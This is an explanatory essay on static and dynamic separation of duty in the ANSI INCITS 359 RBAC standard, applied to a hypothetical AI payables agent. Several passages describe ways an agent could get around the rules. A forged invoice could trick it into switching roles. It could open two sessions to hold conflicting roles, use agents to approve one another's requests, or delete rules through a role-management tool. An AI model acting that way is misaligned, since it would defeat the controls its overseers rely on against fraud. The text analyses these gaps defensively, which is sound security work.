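# Static and dynamic separation of duty in the ANSI INCITS 359 RBAC standard, applied to AI agent sessions

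## What the standard defines and why it separates duties

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way of deciding who may do what in a computer system. An administrator gives permissions to roles, such as "nurse" or "accounts clerk", and gives those roles to people. When somebody changes jobs, the administrator changes that person's roles and leaves each role's permissions as they are. The American standard for RBAC is ANSI INCITS 359, which the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) developed and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved. By 2010, most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under RBAC, according to an RTI International analysis that appears on *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

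The standard also has two kinds of rules against conflicts of interest. Static separation of duty (SSD) limits which roles a user may hold at all. Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) limits which roles a user may have active at the same time. Both were designed for human staff. An AI agent can run for days, start subtasks and act for several people, so it is much less clear who "the user" is or when one session ends and the next begins.

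### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

Take a purchasing process with four roles. It is an illustration, not a description of any real company's system.

| Role | What the role permits |
|---|---|
| Requester | create a purchase order |
| Approver | approve a purchase order |
| Receiver | confirm that the goods arrived |
| Payer | release the payment |

ANSI's *Information Technology – Role Based Access Control* (2004) describes an RBAC system with five sets: users, roles, operations, objects and permissions. An object is any resource under access control, such as a file, a printer or a database record. An operation is a program that does something for the user when it runs. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects. For example, "release" is an operation, a payment record is an object, and the approval to release payments is a permission. A role is a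 job function, with the authority and responsibility that go with it. A user is a human being, although the standard allows the concept to be extended to "intelligent autonomous agents".

Two relations connect these sets. User assignment, $UA \subseteq USERS \times ROLES$, records which roles each user has. Permission assignment, $PA \subseteq PRMS \times ROLES$, records which permissions each role carries. Both are many-to-many, so a user can have several roles and a role can have several users, and a role can carry several permissions and a permission can belong to several roles. No relation assigns permissions directly to users. For example, a clerk named Dana can release payments because (Dana, Payer) is in $UA$ and (release payments, Payer) is in $PA$.

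Having a role is not yet the same as using it. Dana first opens a session and activates some or all of her roles in it. Each session belongs to exactly one user, while a user may have several sessions. In the notation of ANSI's text, the active roles of a session $s$ must satisfy

$$\mathit{session\_roles}(s) \subseteq \{\, r \in ROLES \mid (\mathit{session\_users}(s),\, r) \in UA \,\}$$

which means that nobody can activate a role that an administrator has not assigned to them. (A role hierarchy, explained below, loosens this a little.) The permissions available in the session are then the union of the permissions of its active roles. If Dana holds Requester and Payer but activates only Requester, she cannot release a payment in that session.

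Critics of the standard wanted to move sessions into an optional part. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, who had written the original proposal for the standard, defended keeping them. In *RBAC Standard Rationale* (2007), they argued that sessions distinguish RBAC from ordinary user groups. Without sessions, all of a user's roles are active all the time, which can break the principle of least privilege (give each user only the access that the work at hand needs). They also pointed out that any system with dynamic separation of duty (DSD) necessarily has some notion of a session. DSD rules apply to sessions, so they are unclear if the definition of a session is vague.

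### Why duties are separated

A person who holds all four purchasing roles can order goods from a firm she secretly owns, approve the order, confirm a delivery that never came and pay the bill. Every step will look authorised because her roles permit it. If she loses the Payer role, she needs a partner to pay the bill, and that person may refuse or tell someone about the fraud.

Separation of duty is meant to ensure that failures within an organisation come about, in ANSI's wording, "only as a result of collusion among individuals". These failures include major errors as well as fraud. To make collusion less likely, organisations are supposed to give the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests. The reasoning is sound for fraud but overstated for errors, because two honest clerks can overlook the same wrong bank account number without colluding. A second person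 reduces the chance of a mistake getting through but cannot rule it out.

Separation of duty comes from accounting and is older than RBAC. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of how authority is spread across systems of AI agents, traces its use in computer security to a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn of NIST applied it to roles in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), the paper that first formalised RBAC. They required that no single individual be able to execute all the transactions in certain sets. They also observed that conditions outside the computer determine what needs separating. Software cannot work out that approving and paying conflict, so somebody in the organisation has to decide that and write it down as a rule.

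The 1992 paper already included static and dynamic forms of separation of duty. The static form required checking only a user's roles. The dynamic form required the system to use both the role and the user's identity when it checked access to a transaction. The later standard makes its dynamic check when a user activates a role. This is simpler to build, but it leaves a gap between the check and the action it is meant to control.

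### Four components, one of them mandatory

The standard divides RBAC into four components. Core RBAC consists of the five sets, two assignment relations and sessions described so far. Hierarchical RBAC adds seniority among roles. If a company makes a Purchasing Manager role senior to Approver, every purchasing manager gains the Approver's permissions and counts as an authorised user of that role, with no separate assignment. The hierarchy can be general, meaning any partial order, so that a role can inherit from several others, or limited, so that each role has only one immediate junior.

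The third component is static separation of duty (SSD). Each SSD rule names a set of roles and a number $n$, and forbids any user to hold $n$ or more roles from the set. The fourth component, dynamic separation of duty (DSD), applies the same kind of rule to the roles active in a session. The simplest case is a pair of roles that exclude each other. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), the public draft of the standard, gives the example of one role that requests expenditures and another that approves them.

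To conform, a system must meet all of the core specification. The other three components are optional, and the application's needs determine which ones to include. A product can therefore conform to the standard without enforcing any separation of duty.

Core RBAC even works slightly against separation of duty. The draft by Ferraiolo and colleagues required that users be able to exercise the permissions of several roles simultaneously, and deliberately excluded products that allow only one active role at a time. In 2007 Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu confirmed that they had made this choice "after considerable debate". One of their reasons was that a limit of one role per user pushes administrators into creating a few very large roles. That reason is fair, but the requirement also means that a core-only product lets someone who holds both Approver and Payer activate them together.

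Some RBAC software omits the standard's optional parts. The *py-fortress README* describes a Python library with users, roles, permissions and selective role activation. It links to the INCITS 359 specification and lists hierarchies, SSD and DSD as features found in the larger, related Apache Fortress but not in py-fortress. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu reported that NIST's own reference implementation, the Role Control Center, met the requirements for core, general hierarchies and SSD, but only by relying on the sessions of the systems it managed, because it had none of its own. "Conforms to INCITS 359" on a data sheet is therefore not enough for a buyer who cares about conflicts of interest, who has to ask which components the product has.

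Even in a product with all four components, the SSD and DSD rules constrain only roles. They cannot express "Nobody may pay an order that they approved," because that rule depends on a particular order and its history. This limit was deliberate, as Ferraiolo and colleagues admitted a feature only if it was well understood in the research literature and had at least one commercial or reference implementation. They knew of richer static constraints, covering operations and objects, but of no commercial product that implemented them. *AuthorityLens* cites earlier work by Sandhu in 1988 and by Simon and Zurko in 1997 as showing that separation may depend on execution history and task structure as well as static permissions.

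### From the 2000 proposal to the current edition

Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn presented the first proposal at an ACM workshop in Berlin in July 2000, where it drew a published rebuttal from Jaeger and Tidswell. The public draft followed in August 2001 and went to INCITS for fast-track processing that October. Comments from an INCITS technical committee led to editorial and some substantive changes, and ANSI approved the standard on 3 February 2004.

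A task group called CS1.1, whose members included Microsoft, Hitachi Data Systems and the Veterans Health Administration, then took up the revision. *RBAC Standard Revision*, an archived NIST notice, listed an expected duration of six to twelve months. NIST dates the revision to 2007–2012, and the new edition, INCITS 359-2012, came out on 29 May 2012.

That edition is still current in 2026. ANSI's web store labels INCITS's *Information technology – Role Based Access Control* (2012) "Most recent" and gives it the suffix R2022, for a reaffirmation in 2022. NIST's page, which NIST has archived but updated in March 2026, also lists the 2012 edition as the current standard. The commercial catalogue GlobalSpec lists it as "inactive", but ANSI approves the standard, so its store is the better authority on the standard's status. In 2026 INCITS also reaffirmed a related standard, INCITS 459, *Requirements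 for the Implementation and Interoperability of Role Based Access Control* (2011).

Public evidence suggests that the 2012 revision did not change SSD, DSD or sessions. ANSI's scope statement for that edition still covers static and dynamic constraints, user sessions, and the enforcement of constraints when a user activates a role. It limits the standard to constraints that are local to the RBAC system and concern separation of duty or cardinality (limits on numbers). Constraints that depend on outside information went into a companion standard, INCITS 494, ANSI's *Role Based Access Control – Policy-Enhanced* (2012), which can include dynamic attributes such as the time of day. The definition of a role that ANSI's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359* quotes from the 2012 edition matches the 2004 wording. A developer's slides, Community Over Code's *Towards an Attribute Based Role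 Based Access Control System* (2024), list the same four components under the heading of INCITS 359.

None of this shows whether the committee changed individual formulas in the 2012 edition. The definitions and formulas in this section and later ones come from the 2004 text, so anyone building to the 2012 edition should compare them with the copy on sale.

### AI agents and the payables agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is a function that a developer has made available to the model, such as "look up an order" or "release a payment". The model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program reads that text, calls the tool and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. When a tool calls another service, the program usually sends an access token, a credential that the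 service accepts as proof of certain permissions until it expires or somebody revokes it. The service checks the token, but it checks which roles are active at that moment only if its developers built it to do so.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, a guide to secure agent design published in September 2025, treats a role as the upper limit on what an agent can access. An agent with a DataReader role could not call a tool that writes data or sends messages, even if its plan mistakenly included that step. Within that limit, the system can give the agent a narrower set of tools for each task. When the guide was published, agent frameworks such as CrewAI had not yet implemented roles of this kind.

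A payables agent, also hypothetical, joins the purchasing process and holds two of the four roles, Approver and Payer. It approves each new purchase order if the budget covers it, and releases the payment once a human Receiver has confirmed delivery. A company might well give one agent both roles, since both are clerical and use the same records.

Whether the agent can use both roles depends on the product and its rules. With core RBAC alone, the agent can keep both roles active all day. Under an SSD rule that makes Approver and Payer exclusive, the administrator could not have assigned it both. Under the equivalent DSD rule, the agent keeps both roles but has to drop one before it activates the other in the same session. The choice of rule matters as much as the choice of component. In the ANSI standard's purchasing example, no user may hold three of the four purchasing roles. The payables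 agent holds two, so that rule would allow this.

The company could also split the agent in two, one to approve and one to pay. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers points to this pattern in financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper also relays a warning that the separation turns into self-approval where agents can approve one another's requests. A person cannot approve their own request, but an agent may be able to get the same result by routing the request through another agent. Two agents with separate roles formally satisfy an SSD rule, but whether they make fraud or error harder depends on whether the second agent actually checks the first one's work.

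## Checking for conflicts when a role is assigned

The system checks an SSD rule when an administrator assigns a role to a user, before anybody opens a session. It refuses the assignment if the user would then hold too many roles from a conflicting set.

### The rule as a count

In the standard's notation, an SSD rule is a pair $(rs, n)$: no user may hold $n$ or more of the roles in the set $rs$. The formal version in ANSI's text is

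$$\forall (rs,n) \in SSD,\ \forall t \subseteq rs:\ |t| \ge n \Rightarrow \bigcap_{r \in t} \mathit{assigned\_users}(r) = \emptyset$$

where $\mathit{assigned\_users}(r)$ is the set of users who hold role $r$. To check a rule this way, take every group $t$ of $n$ or more roles from the set, list the users of each role in the group, and confirm that nobody is on all the lists.

Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, give an equivalent that is easier to read:

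$$\forall (rs,n) \in SSD,\ \forall u \in USERS:\ |\mathit{assigned\_roles}(u) \cap rs| < n$$

Each user may be assigned at most $n-1$ roles from the set. The two formulas agree because a user who holds $n$ or more roles from the set is on the list for each of those roles. Conversely, a user who is on every list for a group of $n$ or more roles from the set holds at least $n$ of them.

The standard requires $n$ to be at least 2 and at most the number of roles in the set. If $n$ were 1, nobody could hold any of the roles, and if $n$ exceeded the number of roles, nobody could break the rule. Earlier RBAC models defined static exclusion only for pairs of roles. The standard treats this as too restrictive and lets the administrator choose both the size of the set and the number of roles that counts as a violation.

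In *Role-Based Access Control*, a simplified rewrite of the standard, Liu and Stoller use $n$ for the largest number of roles a user *may* hold, which they find more intuitive. Their $n$ is therefore one less than the standard's for the same rule. If an administrator copied the standard's purchasing rule (four roles, $n = 3$) unchanged into a system built on their version, a user could hold three of the four roles, which the rule is meant to prevent.

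### What each command checks

When there is no role hierarchy, four of the standard's administrative commands could cause a user's assigned roles to violate an SSD rule, and each command checks for this.

| Command | What it does | When the system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CreateSsdSet | creates a named rule from a role set and a number $n$ | the name is in use, a role does not exist, $n$ is out of range, or some user already holds $n$ or more of the roles |
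| AssignUser | gives a user a role | the user or role does not exist, the user already has the role, or the new role would break any SSD rule |
| AddSsdRoleMember | adds a role to an existing rule and leaves $n$ as it was | the rule or role does not exist, the role is already in the rule, or some user would then hold $n$ or more of the roles |
| SetSsdSetCardinality | changes a rule's $n$ | the rule does not exist, the new $n$ is out of range, or some user already holds that many of the roles |

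Suppose the payables agent already holds Approver and Payer when the company decides that these roles conflict. The administrator runs CreateSsdSet with the rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2), and the command fails because one user holds both roles. The standard has no option to apply a rule only to new assignments, so the administrator must remove one of the roles from the agent before creating the rule. The review functions AssignedUsers and AssignedRoles, which every conforming system must have, can help the administrator find such conflicts.

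Tightening an existing rule also fails if the agent's current roles would violate the new version. The agent's two roles are compatible with a rule over all four purchasing roles with $n = 3$, but if the administrator tries to lower $n$ to 2, SetSsdSetCardinality fails. Likewise, if the administrator tries to add Approver to the rule ({Requester, Payer}, 2), AddSsdRoleMember fails because the agent already holds two of the three roles the rule would then cover.

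Clearing an old conflict takes more care when the user is a running agent. DeassignUser removes a role from a user, but the user may have that role active in a session at the time. The standard lets the implementer choose whether to end the session, deactivate the role within it, or wait for the session to end normally. Waiting is tolerable for a clerk who logs off at the end of the day, but an agent's session might last for days, and the agent could keep releasing payments as a Payer until it ends. CreateSsdSet would still succeed during that time because it checks only role assignments. It is safer to end the session, or at least deactivate the role, before creating the rule.

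DeleteSsdSet removes an SSD rule completely, and its only precondition is that the rule exists. An administrator who wants to make a forbidden assignment can delete the rule first, although they can't restore it until they have cleared the conflict. Li, Byun and Bertino observe that the standard's drafters did not take up a suggestion to standardise administrative features, so each product has its own way of deciding who may run commands like DeleteSsdSet. If the company gave the payables agent a tool for managing roles, an SSD rule would be little protection against the agent.

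### How many people a rule requires

A user may or may not hold each of the four purchasing roles, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations. With $n = 3$, the system allows the 11 combinations with at most two purchasing roles (1 with none, 4 with one and 6 with two). It refuses the four combinations of three roles and the one combination of all four.

The rule also fixes the smallest number of users who can cover the whole process. Each user can hold at most $n-1$ roles from the set, so $m$ users can cover at most $m(n-1)$ of them. To cover $k$ roles they need $m(n-1) \ge k$. Handing out the roles in batches of $n-1$ achieves this with no users to spare, so the minimum is

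$$m_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{k}{n-1} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| $n$ | Most roles one user can hold | Allowed combinations, out of 16 | Fewest users to cover all four roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 2 |

Moving from $n = 4$ to $n = 3$ stops one person from holding three roles while a colleague holds the fourth, but it does not raise the minimum number of people. No value of $n$ sets that minimum at three for a single rule over all four roles. A company that wants three can write a rule over fewer roles, such as ({Requester, Approver, Payer}, 2), which requires a different user for each of those three roles and lets any of them also be the Receiver.

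Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, discuss a similar four-step purchase taken from Clark and Wilson. They suggest requiring at least three people for the whole task, and also that nobody who can order goods can authorise payment for them. The minimum number of users covers only the first requirement. Under the $n = 3$ rule, two people are enough and all six pairs of roles are allowed, including Approver with Payer. If the company adds the rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2), the allowed combinations fall from 11 to 10, but the minimum is still two people, for example one with Requester and Approver and another with Receiver and Payer.

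All of this arithmetic counts users as the system records them, so two agent identities with the same owner count as two.

### Senior roles

A role hierarchy lets people use a role's permissions without being assigned that role. Suppose a company has the rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2) and creates a Purchasing Lead role that is senior to both. Dana is assigned only Purchasing Lead. If the system counted only assigned roles, her count for this rule would be zero, yet she could approve orders and pay for them. Li, Byun and Bertino describe this loophole for systems in which a senior role inherits the permissions of its junior roles but its members do not count as members of those roles.

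The standard closes this gap by replacing $\mathit{assigned\_users}$ with $\mathit{authorized\_users}$ in the SSD formula. The authorized users of a role are everyone who holds it plus everyone who holds a role senior to it. Dana now counts as an authorized user of both Approver and Payer, which breaks the rule. To conform, a product with both role hierarchies and SSD must use this version of the formula.

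Changes to the hierarchy also need a check, because they can create a conflict without anyone receiving a new role. Suppose Dana holds Purchasing Manager and Payer, which are unrelated, and an administrator uses AddInheritance to make Purchasing Manager senior to Approver. This would make Dana an authorized user of both Approver and Payer, so the system refuses the change.

A binding annex of the standard forbids putting two roles from the same chain of seniority in one SSD set, whatever the value of $n$. If Purchasing Manager is senior to Approver, every purchasing manager is authorized for both, so a rule separating the two roles with $n = 2$ would leave Purchasing Manager with no possible members. But the annex also forbids rules that would meet the formal conditions for CreateSsdSet. Under the rule ({Purchasing Manager, Approver, Payer}, 3), for example, a purchasing manager counts for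 two roles, which is within the limit. Two products could reasonably differ on whether to accept this rule.

There is a more serious mismatch in AssignUser. The English text requires that "the SSD constraints are satisfied after assignment". The formula beside it adds the new user only to the role that the administrator is assigning, and leaves out the junior roles that come with it. This matters in the following sequence:

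1. The company has the rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2).
2. An administrator creates Purchasing Lead, which has no members yet, and makes it senior to Approver and Payer. AddInheritance succeeds both times, since no user is affected.
3. The administrator assigns Dana to Purchasing Lead.

A system that follows the English text refuses step 3. A system that follows the formula literally adds Dana to Purchasing Lead, finds nobody new in Approver or Payer, and allows the assignment, so Dana can do both jobs. Liu and Stoller's version avoids this by counting each user's authorized roles after updating the assignments. Anyone buying or building a product with role hierarchies can use these three steps as a test.

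Liu and Stoller found a different error in AddInheritance for limited hierarchies, where each role has at most one immediate junior. A faulty definition of direct inheritance makes the command's condition impossible to meet, so the command never succeeds. Developers would notice this the first time they tried the command, but they could easily miss the AssignUser error, which appears only when somebody tries a forbidden assignment through a senior role.

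Kuhn (1997), in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, worked out a stricter treatment of senior roles about six years before ANSI approved the standard. The paper distinguishes exclusion at authorization time from exclusion at run time. Authorization-time exclusion, which corresponds to SSD in the standard, means a user cannot be authorized for two exclusive roles. Run-time exclusion, which corresponds to DSD, lets a user be authorized for both but not have both active in a session. Authorization-time exclusion is stronger because a user who cannot have both roles cannot activate both.

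In Kuhn's model, activating a senior role also activates its juniors. The standard leaves this choice to the implementer. Kuhn proved that, under either kind of exclusion, two exclusive roles cannot inherit each other, directly or indirectly, and cannot have a common senior role. A system with any exclusive roles therefore cannot have a "root" role that inherits every other role. The standard would allow a Purchasing Lead role to exist as long as nobody held it, but such a role would have no practical use. Two exclusive roles can still have a common junior, such as an Employee role with the permissions that all staff need.

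The ban on a root role matters for agents because a developer who gives an agent an all-purpose administrator role to get a prototype working has given it every conflicting pair of roles.

### The same permission in another role

Static separation of duty (SSD) rules limit how many roles from a conflicting set a user can be assigned, but a user's ability to commit fraud depends on their permissions. If a permission appears in more than one role, a user can comply with every SSD rule and still do both halves of a sensitive task.

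Suppose the finance department creates a Month-End Clerk role to clear overdue invoices and includes the permission to release payments. The payables agent holds Approver and Month-End Clerk. Only one of these roles is in the set restricted by the rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2), so AssignUser allows both assignments, and the agent can approve an order and pay for it. The standard doesn't require a check for this conflict when the administrator sets up the new role either, because SSD changes the conditions for AssignUser but not for GrantPermission, the command that adds a permission to a role.

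A user can also get the privileges of an excluded role through a combination of other roles. In Kuhn's example, roles P and Q are exclusive and Q has the privileges *b* and *c*. Role R has *b*, and role S has *c*. A user who holds P, R and S has all of Q's privileges without holding Q.

Kuhn stated the goal as a safety condition that no user may have all the permissions required for any task that needs separation. He then asked how freely exclusive roles can share permissions while still meeting this condition. Under what he called complete exclusion, no other role in the system has any of an exclusive role's permissions. Combined with authorization-time exclusion, this guarantees safety if the company has split the task's permissions between exclusive roles. Partial exclusion requires only that each of two exclusive roles has at least one permission that the other lacks, which is necessary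 for safety but does not guarantee it.

Complete exclusion would forbid the Month-End Clerk role as the finance department designed it. Kuhn suggested putting each sensitive permission in its own role and letting other roles inherit that role. If Month-End Clerk gets permission to release payments only by inheriting Payer, its members become authorized users of Payer and the SSD rule applies to them.

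Li, Tripunitara and Bizri distinguish separation of duty, which is a goal about permissions, from an SSD rule, which is a mechanism that may or may not achieve it. If a single role has all the permissions for a task, no SSD rule can achieve the goal, because a user with only that role can never break a rule. In their example, Engineering and Quality staff can both order goods, and Finance staff can pay. Keeping ordering and paying apart takes two rules, one for Engineering and Finance and another for Quality and Finance. An administrator who thinks of ordering as an engineering task and writes only the first rule still allows a user with the Quality and Finance roles to both order and pay.

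They also studied how hard it is to tell whether a set of rules achieves its goal. Checking whether the current assignments obey the rules is fast, but checking whether the rules would enforce the goal under every possible assignment is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. This holds even in the simplest setting, where every rule concerns a pair of roles and the goal is that no single user has all of a task's permissions. They thought the result cast doubt on the whole approach of enforcing separation through exclusive roles.

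That conclusion seems too pessimistic for most companies. The same paper shows how to translate the question into Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem that good software exists to solve, and administrators need to rerun the check only when the hierarchy or the sensitive permissions change. If the goal is only that nobody can complete a task alone, a simpler method is to list every user's total permissions after each change and compare them with the task's requirements. This takes time roughly proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of roles and permissions. It would have caught the Month-End Clerk problem as soon as somebody gave the agent that role.

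None of these checks detects conflicts that arise from what an agent's tools can do. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri assume that having one permission never amounts to having another, but an agent's tools can violate this assumption. If an Approver's tools include one that runs arbitrary commands on the accounts database, the agent may be able to mark an invoice for payment without the permission named "release payment". The list of permissions would show no conflict, so someone who knows the tools has to judge what each one can do.

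### What SSD gives and costs with agents

The main attraction of SSD for agents is that it does not depend on how they behave. The standard's functions for opening sessions, activating roles and checking access stay the same when a product adds SSD, because the system has already checked for conflicts when an administrator assigned the role. If the payables agent holds Approver but not Payer, a forged invoice may trick it into approving a bad order, but the agent still cannot activate Payer. The number and length of the agent's sessions do not matter either, as long as the system ends access promptly when an administrator removes a role.

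*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for withholding credentials. It argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody has issued, however good it is at reasoning or evasion, so the protection should last as agents become more capable. This is a strong argument for deciding access in advance, but it applies only to routes that the access control system covers, which would not include a password left in a shared file.

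SSD can miss conflicts that arise over time. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe a user, Bob, who places an order. An administrator then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments, and Bob pays for his own order. This breaks no static rule because he never had both permissions at once. They suggest closing all open tasks that involve a permission before taking it away, or keeping a history of who did what on those tasks.

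For human staff this is a minor problem, since people rarely change jobs and most purchase orders are finished within weeks. Agents could make it routine. The 2026 evaluation proposes computing an agent's permissions afresh for each task from its role, the company's policies and the task's context. This is feasible for agents, though not for human employees, because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read. But if a company did this by switching an agent from Approver to Payer between tasks, each assignment would pass the SSD check, and the agent could still approve an order and pay it an hour later. SSD is most useful when role assignments are stable, so a company that reassigns roles for each task also needs a record of what the agent did to each order.

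Stable assignments also make SSD restrictive. An SSD rule prevents the payables agent from paying any order because it can approve some orders, even if it would never both approve and pay the same order. The company must run a second agent or keep a person on one of the jobs. Roles also suit agents poorly in other ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes RBAC as simple to administer but role membership as too coarse for deciding on individual tool calls. Its example is a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the user, the customer relationship, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

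According to the ANSI standard, DSD generally gives an enterprise more operational flexibility than SSD. Kuhn thought run-time exclusion suited organisations too small to divide permissions rigidly among their staff, and suggested auditing afterwards to check that nobody had done both halves of a task. A company with one payables agent and one human clerk is in much the same position, but SSD gives it a firmer guarantee if it can spare the clerk to release payments.

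## Checking for conflicts when a role is activated

The system checks dynamic separation of duty (DSD) rules when an agent activates a role in a session, not when AssignUser assigns the role. The payables agent can therefore hold both Approver and Payer.

### A limit on each session

A DSD rule is a pair $(rs, n)$ with the same limits on $n$ as an SSD rule, but it counts active roles instead of assigned ones. In slightly tidied notation, the formula in ANSI's text is

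$$\forall (rs,n) \in DSD,\ \forall s \in SESSIONS,\ \forall t \subseteq rs:\ t \subseteq \mathit{session\_roles}(s) \Rightarrow |t| < n$$

To check a session this way, take any group $t$ of roles from the set that are all active in the session, and confirm that the group has fewer than $n$ roles. Li, Byun and Bertino again give a shorter equivalent:

$$\forall (rs,n) \in DSD,\ \forall s \in SESSIONS:\ |\mathit{session\_roles}(s) \cap rs| < n$$

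No session may have $n$ or more roles from the set active at once. The formulas agree because the largest group to check is all the active roles in the set.

A DSD rule over the four purchasing roles with $n = 3$ allows the same 11 role combinations as the SSD version, but it applies to the roles active in each session. It does not require a second person, because one user can hold all four roles and activate them in turn.

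A DSD rule makes a user give up Payer only when the user wants a conflicting role. An agent that activates Payer on Monday and never needs Approver can still release payments on Friday. ANSI INCITS 359 therefore overstates DSD's support for least privilege when it claims that DSD keeps permissions from persisting beyond the time a duty requires them.

### Opening a session and changing its roles

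Three functions control which roles are active. CreateSession opens a session for a user with a starting set of active roles, AddActiveRole activates one more, and DropActiveRole deactivates one. In a product with DSD, CreateSession and AddActiveRole have an extra condition, shown in the last row.

| Condition | CreateSession | AddActiveRole | DropActiveRole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user exists | yes | yes | yes |
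| The session identifier is new | yes | | |
| The session exists and belongs to the user | | yes | yes |
| The role exists | yes | yes | yes |
| The user holds the role | yes, for every role in the starting set | yes | |
| The role is not yet active in the session | | yes | |
| The role is active in the session | | | yes |
| The resulting set of active roles satisfies every DSD rule | yes | yes | |

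The system generates the session identifier, so the caller does not have to ensure that it is new. In a product with a role hierarchy, "holds the role" also covers users who hold a role senior to it. DropActiveRole has no DSD condition because removing a role can never raise the count. It also does not require the user to still hold the role, so an agent can drop a role that an administrator has just revoked.

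Suppose the company has the DSD rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2) and the payables agent starts work:

1. The agent's program calls CreateSession with Approver as the only starting role. One role from the set is active, which is below the limit, so the session opens.
2. The agent has an invoice to pay and requests Payer through AddActiveRole. This would make two active roles from the set, so the system refuses. Approver stays active.
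3. The program calls DropActiveRole for Approver. No role from the set is active now.
4. The agent requests Payer again and gets it.

The standard has no command to swap one role for another, so the agent has neither role active between steps 3 and 4. A program that treats the refusal in step 2 as a temporary error and keeps retrying will be refused until it drops the Approver role.

Step 4 doesn't check what the agent did as Approver, so the agent can now pay an order that it approved in step 1. How much this matters depends partly on when the company starts and ends the agent's sessions.

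In ANSI's annex, CreateSession gives the user a default set of active roles, which must satisfy the DSD rules. If a product activates every role the user holds by default, it can never open a default session for the payables agent, because the agent's full set of roles always breaks the rule, so someone has to choose a smaller default. The empty set meets every condition, and an agent that starts with no roles has to request each one when it needs it.

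The annex also lets the user add and drop roles during the session without anyone else's approval. A human employee can therefore decide which job they are doing, but when the user is an agent, it matters which program makes the call. If the language model has AddActiveRole among its tools, a forged invoice that can trick it into paying may also trick it into dropping Approver and activating Payer first. It is safer for the surrounding program to choose the role based on the task, without input from the model.

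### Changing a rule while sessions are open

The administrative commands for DSD rules work like those for SSD rules, except that they check open sessions instead of role assignments. CreateDsdSet fails if any open session already has $n$ or more of the roles active. AddDsdRoleMember and SetDsdSetCardinality fail if the change would make an open session violate the rule. ANSI's annex describes DSD as enforced "only at the time of role activation", which leaves out these checks on administrative changes.

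If staff log off every evening, an administrator can create the DSD rule overnight, but a payables agent that has had both roles active for three days will block the rule until it drops one of them or its session ends. The administrator may also struggle to identify that session, because SessionRoles, the function that lists a session's active roles, is optional in the standard, and the mandatory review functions list only assignments. A company that plans to use DSD with long-running agents should therefore buy a product that has SessionRoles.

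### The cashier and the cash drawer

ANSI illustrates DSD with a shop where a user may hold both the Cashier and Cashier Supervisor roles. A supervisor can acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. A cashier who wants to act as supervisor must first drop the Cashier role, which, according to ANSI, forces the drawer to close.

DropActiveRole only removes a role from the session's active roles. None of the standard's formal functions closes a cash drawer, so the drawer closes only if someone has programmed the till to close it when the cashier role is dropped.

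Closing the drawer provides much of the protection in this example. If it stayed open, a user could enter a false correction as Cashier, switch roles, and acknowledge the correction as Cashier Supervisor. This wouldn't break the DSD rule, because the two roles would never be active together.

Purchasing is harder to handle than the shop. Closing the drawer ends the conflict between the two shop roles, but an approved order still exists after the agent drops Approver. The order is then ready for payment, which gives the agent a reason to switch to Payer.

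A developer can still write an equivalent of closing the drawer. Before the agent drops the Approver role, its program could finish or cancel any approval in progress, wait for running tool calls to return, and revoke access tokens it obtained for the role. These steps should come before DropActiveRole because some of them may need the role's permissions. Similarly, closing the drawer is presumably a cashier's task, and a user who has already dropped Cashier may no longer have permission to do it. If a step fails, the program should not request Payer.

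### One session or all of a user's sessions

ANSI's text twice describes DSD as limiting the roles a user can activate "within or across" their sessions. The cashier example also relies on this wider meaning, since it finds no conflict as long as the same *user* cannot assume both roles at once.

The formula is narrower because it applies to each session separately. Likewise, the CreateSession function checks only the roles for the new session, and AddActiveRole checks only the session it is about to change. The English description of CreateDsdSet also refers to roles active "in the same session".

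The payables agent can therefore get around the rule without dropping either role. It opens one session with Approver and another with Payer. Each session has only one active role from the set, so both calls succeed, and the agent can approve an order in one session and pay it in the other. ANSI INCITS 359 defines a user's available permissions as those of the roles active across all the user's sessions, so the agent now has both sets of permissions at once.

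One sentence in the standard requires that no "subject" activate $n$ or more roles from the set, but the standard never defines "subject", so the sentence does little to settle the matter. The description of CheckAccess, the function that decides whether an action may go ahead, mentions the subject of a session, which fits the narrower meaning but doesn't prove it.

Ahn and Sandhu, in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, had already separated the two rules in 1999. Their session-based DSD limits the conflicting roles in any single session. Their user-based DSD limits the conflicting roles in all of a user's sessions taken together. In the standard's notation, and leaving role hierarchies aside, a user-based rule would be

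$$\forall (rs,n) \in DSD,\ \forall u \in USERS:\ \Big|\Big(\bigcup_{s \in \mathit{user\_sessions}(u)} \mathit{session\_roles}(s)\Big) \cap rs\Big| < n$$

Any system that satisfies the user-based rule also satisfies the session-based one, because one session cannot contain more active roles than all of the user's sessions together. The reverse is false, as the example of the agent with two sessions shows.

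The standard's formula checks for conflicts within a single session. Its conformance clause refers to the functional specifications, so a product that checks each session separately conforms, even if a buyer reading the surrounding prose would expect otherwise. The quickest way to find out whether a product also checks across sessions is to open two sessions as the same user and activate a different conflicting role in each.

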